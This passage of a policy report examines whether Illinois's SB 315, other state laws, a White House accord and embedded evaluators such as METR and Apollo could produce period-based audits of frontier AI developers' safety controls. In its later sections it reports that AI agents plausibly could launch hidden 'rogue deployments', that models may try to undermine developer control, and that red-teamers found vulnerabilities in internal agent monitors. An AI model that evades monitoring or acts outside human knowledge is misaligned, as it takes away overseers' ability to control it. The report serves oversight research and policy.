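
To produce a Type II equivalent, a law or promise must provide for a stated period, tests of operation, access to non-public records, an independent assessor and a published result. Most current arrangements provide for only one or two of these.

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice doesn't specify who provides the assurance, so an internal audit department would be enough. The company's board is the only required recipient of the results.

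California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act that December. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Another law firm, Akerman, writes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework.

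California can still act after something goes wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may bring out records that no voluntary reviewer would see. But the 80 incidents, like the broken commitments that raters list, are reported without the number of times the controls should have worked.

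Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt more with the assessors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, with some protection from lawsuits for certified companies. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would help a developer or a regulator find out who an auditor is but wouldn't require anyone to commission an audit.

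### Illinois

The strongest law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

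The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation.

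Law firms disagree about how much the auditor has to examine. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls.

The scope of the audit could decide whether anyone tests the whistleblowing process. The Act requires developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. A Type II auditor could easily test these duties, because each open report requires a new update every month. But an auditor who examined only the framework section might never look at them.

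Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the Act as a move towards making companies show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". That is the aim of a Type II audit. But an annual audit doesn't have to cover a whole year. An auditor could come every March and check only what is in place that month. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants' standards allow both point-in-time and period reports. The developer and its auditor should specify a twelve-month period in their contract, or the state should ask for one.

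National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the framework duty and the audit duty. An auditor who begins that month will have almost no conduct under the Act to test, so the first report could be little more than a Type I. Results covering a full year would arrive in 2029. Developers that already have frameworks could avoid this delay by having their 2027 conduct tested too.

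TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois AI accountability bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* (2026) reported. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

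TechNet has a point about vague frameworks. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal use of models, but leaves much of the detail to the developer. An auditor may therefore still have to decide what counts as an "appropriate" safeguard.

Latham & Watkins describe the standard as whether the developer has "substantially complied". An auditor could then pass a company that missed a few deadlines. A favourable overall result could also hide one release made without safety tests, so the public summary should include the number of failures.

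### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody can enforce the accord in court.

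The companies describe their promise slightly differently. Anthropic wrote that they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so a company could keep the pledge by hiring someone to test a model, without ever having its controls audited. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is closer to SOC 2, but an assessment of the controls' design alone would satisfy it.

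### Company promises

Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and G42 had both committed to third-party compliance reviews. As written, these are the nearest voluntary equivalent to a Type II audit. An assessor could turn Anthropic's yearly review of its main procedural commitments into a Type II audit by setting the start and end dates of the period covered and listing every occasion when each commitment applied. METR's list of its publications up to 5 November 2026 includes many reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and monitoring, but no review of this kind.

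In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic has gone further so far. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

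Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three access tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

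| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor for it |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

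Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week pilot. Goodfire's work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its promise under the White House accord, but has not kept Sam Altman's 12 September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If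 an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These limits would matter a great deal in a Type II audit. An engineer who skipped an evaluation may not be on the approved list, and may not want her employer to know she is talking to the auditor. Messages between colleagues are also among the best records of when someone first noticed a problem.

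Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor could accept this restriction more easily than the approved list, since auditors shouldn't rely on interviews alone. Apollo may also say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

METR's work at OpenAI could come closest to testing whether controls operated as they should. A training run has a start, an end and detailed records, and METR will have access to the monitoring records for the run it studies. If the monitors were supposed to check the run throughout, METR could count the hours when they didn't. Its stated aim, though, is to find misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed. That tests how good the monitors are, and an auditor would also check whether they ran when they were supposed to.

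### Reviews published so far

METR has published outside reviews of Anthropic's work since October 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

One later review, which assessed adequacy rather than compliance, shows that an outside reviewer can disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

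METR has also examined working safeguards. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a comparable exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research. An auditor needs tests like these to judge whether a control is strong enough. But even if a monitor stopped every attack during the three weeks, the test would not show whether it had been switched off for the whole of the previous month.

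For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. This is an important finding about risk, but it doesn't show how often any particular safeguard failed.

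*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, reports a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. METR disclosed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

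Redactions should be less of a problem for a Type II report. Evidence about research speed is commercially valuable, but a competitor gains very little from learning that a developer tested eleven of its twelve releases on time. Readers would have good reason to question a developer that redacted that figure.

None of these METR reviews tests whether a developer followed its safety framework over a period. The table shows how close each current arrangement comes to testing this.

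| Arrangement | Period | Tests of operation | Non-public access | Independent assessor | Published result | Could it yield a Type II equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, commitment 8 | Not fixed | Possible | Likely | Not required | Report to the board | Only if the company adds an outside auditor, a fixed period and a public report |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | None | No audit access | None | The developer's own documents | No, because neither requires an audit |
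| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audit, but period unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes | High-level summary | Yes, probably from 2029. It lacks a clear twelve-month period, common criteria and published failure counts |
| White House accord | None | Not clearly promised | Unclear | Promised | Unclear | Only if companies commission period audits. It lacks enforcement and agreed terms |
| Anthropic's and G42's promised compliance reviews | About yearly at Anthropic | Likely, for procedures | Depends on the contract | Third party | Uncertain | Yes, with a list of controls, complete populations and a public report |
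| METR at Anthropic | No fixed audit period | Some safeguards | Extensive | Yes, chosen by Anthropic | Yes, with redactions | Yes, if METR or a partner also tests a list of controls over a fixed period |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Pilots, including one of six weeks and one of four months | Possible for monitoring | Limited by project | Yes, chosen by OpenAI | Promised, with limits | Not yet. They lack a framework-wide scope, free access to staff and a full audit period |
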